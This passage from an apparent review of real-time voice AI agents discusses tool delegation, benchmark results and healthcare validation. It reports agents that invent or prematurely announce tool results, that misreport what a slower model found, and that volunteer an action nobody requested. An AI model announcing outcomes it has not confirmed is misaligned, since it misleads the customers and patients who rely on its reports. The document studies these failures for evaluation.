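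Timeouts are trickier because a payment service may process a refund and then fail to reply. If the assistant tries again, the customer could get the money twice. Before retrying, the software should check the order record. It can also give each refund a unique number so the payment service can ignore a second request with the same number. Until the assistant knows the outcome, it should say, "I've sent the request, but I can't yet see whether it worked."

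### Announcing a result too early

The typical failure is that the assistant says "That's done" while the tool is still running. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in current commercial products. It tested five voice agents in 700 conversations with a simulated user. In many of these, the user made five requests at once, then changed one while the tools, which took 5 to 60 seconds, were still running. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live then repeatedly invented results for other requests, and sometimes announced them before the tools had finished. This finding comes from listening to the recordings, and the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

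When the user withdrew a request, GPT-Live left out the unwanted result in 40% of conversations, while the other four agents did so in 85–95%. Each figure is based on 20 conversations. The test scored what the agents said, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped a refund the user no longer wanted.

Interruptions also caused agents to leave out information. In tests where the user interrupted the agent as it read out a list of five items, GPT-Live omitted 3.5% of the information overall, while GPT-Realtime-2 omitted 79%. One likely cause is that a system counts audio as heard once it has sent it, even if the user's device never played it. A caller who interrupts while the agent is reading the terms of a refund might then agree to them without hearing about a return fee.

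A developer can prevent the worst of these errors by letting only the order system trigger the scripted sentence "The refund has gone through". The fast model can still talk about other things, but the developer has to stop it from announcing a refund in its own words, and a prompt alone may not be enough.

### How often voice agents complete a task

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) used 100 recordings of real people, with their pauses and changes of mind. The speakers asked for things like a flight booking or a new delivery address, and many requests needed several tool calls in a row. To pass, a system had to call exactly the right tools with every detail correct.

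| System | Passed | Passed when speakers corrected themselves | Replied | Average time to the useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 96% | 6.89 s |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 78% | 4.25 s |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 7.26 s |
| Cascade | 45% | 18% | 100% | 10.12 s |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 94% | 6.65 s |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 96% | 8.40 s |

The tools were local stand-ins that responded instantly, so real services would take longer. The self-correction scores are rough. Lin and colleagues count 21 self-correction recordings, but the published percentages fit a total of 17. With only 17, one recording changes a score by about six points.

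One speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed it to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 began searching for Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because its speech recogniser had finalised the first version of the request. Only GPT-Realtime got everything right. Searching for the wrong city does no harm, but booking a ticket that early would. In about 42% of cases, Grok made its first tool call before the speaker had finished, compared with 11% for GPT-Realtime.

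Ultravox ran the right search but talked over the speaker and said, "I'll update your passport number right away." Filler phrases make waiting easier, but nobody had asked Ultravox to update a passport number.

Gemini Live 3.1 had the opposite fault. It said nothing in 22 of the 100 cases, though it had called tools in 86% of those. A customer who hears nothing will probably repeat the request, which is another reason to make sure the payment service can't issue the same refund twice.

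Newer models do better on some tests. When Hu and colleagues ran the same recordings later in the year, the best score was 65%, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a turn-based model that received the whole request before acting. Progress has been much faster on τ-Voice, a set of 278 simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. In March, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reported that voice agents completed 31–51% of the tasks with clean sound and 26–38% with noise and varied accents, while GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

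Sierra, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. He and colleagues cite a leaderboard figure of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on the English tasks by the end of October. That almost equals the text score from March, though about 15% of tasks still fail. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1 ranks first on Tau3, a newer version of the test, with GPT-6 Astra doing the slower work.

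Tasks that need a long chain of actions are harder for live assistants. On EVA-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, computer support and medical staffing, Hu and colleagues' best system completed 57% of tasks, compared with 68% for GPT-Realtime-2 and 78% for a text model. Some of these tasks need six to eight successful tool calls. In simpler tests, the fast model recognised 92–97% of the requests that needed a tool. At that rate, it would recognise all the requests in a task with eight separate delegations 51–78% of the time, assuming the misses were independent.

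A correct tool call also doesn't prove that anything changed. τ-Voice checks the final state of a simulated database, but Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked the outside state or a record of the actions carried out. None of the three systems' published reports they examined in detail measured what happened to a task after an interruption. OpenAI now advises developers to trace a request from the user's words, through the tools that ran and the resulting state of the application, to what the agent told the user.

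### What the fast model can say while it waits

Delegating a question to a slower model does not prevent errors in what the fast model says on its own. Suppose a caller asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The fast model starts the lookup and says, "Let me check, but that's usually fine." The slower model may return a correct warning about bleeding three seconds later, but the caller has already heard the wrong answer and perhaps hung up.

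The fast model may also fail to detect that it needs help. Yu and colleagues measured how well SALMONN-duo could distinguish the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. Before further training, it scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on six sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those scores are high enough to be useful for saving computation, but much too low for deciding which medical questions the fast model can safely answer alone.

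Passing every request to the slower model doesn't solve the problem either. On a simplified version of τ-Voice, SALMONN-duo's hallucination rate was 0.83 after its initial training and still 0.78 in a version that always delegated. Many task failures came from the fast model inventing facts, misreporting what the slower model had found, or breaking the company's rules.

Training that rewarded the model for avoiding false statements and rule-breaking lowered the hallucination rate to 0.62. Adding a penalty for delegating to the slower model when no tool was needed raised it again to 0.72, so relying less on the slower model reduced accuracy. The final version completed 64% of the tasks. If the hallucination rate is the share of conversations with at least one false or unsupported statement, then at least 36% of conversations completed the task and still contained one. A benchmark that checks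 only the final database would count those conversations as successes.

Hu and colleagues' system avoids some of this by blocking speech while the tool runs. But some of the tools in Joi-Bench-Task took a minute, and that much silence would be too long for a phone call. A compromise is to use pre-approved fillers during the wait and run a fast guardrail on anything else the fast model says, in addition to the model's own safety training.

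Repeating the result introduces errors too. When Yu and colleagues made SALMONN-duo use the slower model's answer every time, its final spoken answer matched that answer in correctness 94–99% of the time, depending on the questions. A mismatch of up to 6% might be tolerable for trivia but not for doses or payments. For those, the system should play the checked text through a speech synthesiser instead of letting the fast model rephrase it.

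### Use with real customers and patients

Companies already sell voice agents that can give refunds. One is Yuma Voice AI. According to its documentation, as described by Xu and colleagues, the agent identifies the caller, finds the order, asks for spoken confirmation and then makes the change. It can cancel an order, change an address or hand the call to a person. This resembles the procedure in the refund table, but the account comes from the vendor and doesn't show how often the agent pays the wrong person or whether it can reverse a mistake.

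None of the recent systems that Xu and colleagues discuss has demonstrated in an independent evaluation that it can handle a spoken request from start to finish. This would include authorising and executing the request, checking the resulting record, repairing any failure and confirming the outcome with the person who asked. Researchers have tested parts of this process separately, usually with simulated users and tools. Real services also involve expired permissions, half-finished changes and other people editing the same record.

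In health care, the closest thing to an evaluated deployment in Xu and colleagues' survey is a supervised voice agent that assesses patients before they reach hospital and has a clinician confirm its findings. They interpret results like this as evidence that a tool fits into clinical work, not that it improves patients' health. OpenAI quotes a customer that uses GPT-Live-1 for conversations with patients, but the figures it gives are about software. The customer removed 23,000 lines of code, which doesn't show whether patients got the right appointments.

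Hussein (October 2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter way to decide whether such a system is ready. The proposal covers six areas: recognising medically important speech, preserving its meaning, fitting local medical practice, spotting danger and reaching a person who can help, making sure the patient understands and can act, and governance. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical, and a good result in one area couldn't make up for a critical failure in another.

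The framework's result can differ greatly from an average score. A system that misses one warning sign in ten can still average 97.5% if it scores 99% in each of five other areas. Hussein's own example is a hypothetical Somali-language service that calls patients after surgery, where one missed warning sign could prevent deployment despite good average results. Hussein calls the framework an untested proposal and sets no universal numerical thresholds, so hospitals would still have to find out whether it is practical and makes patients safer.
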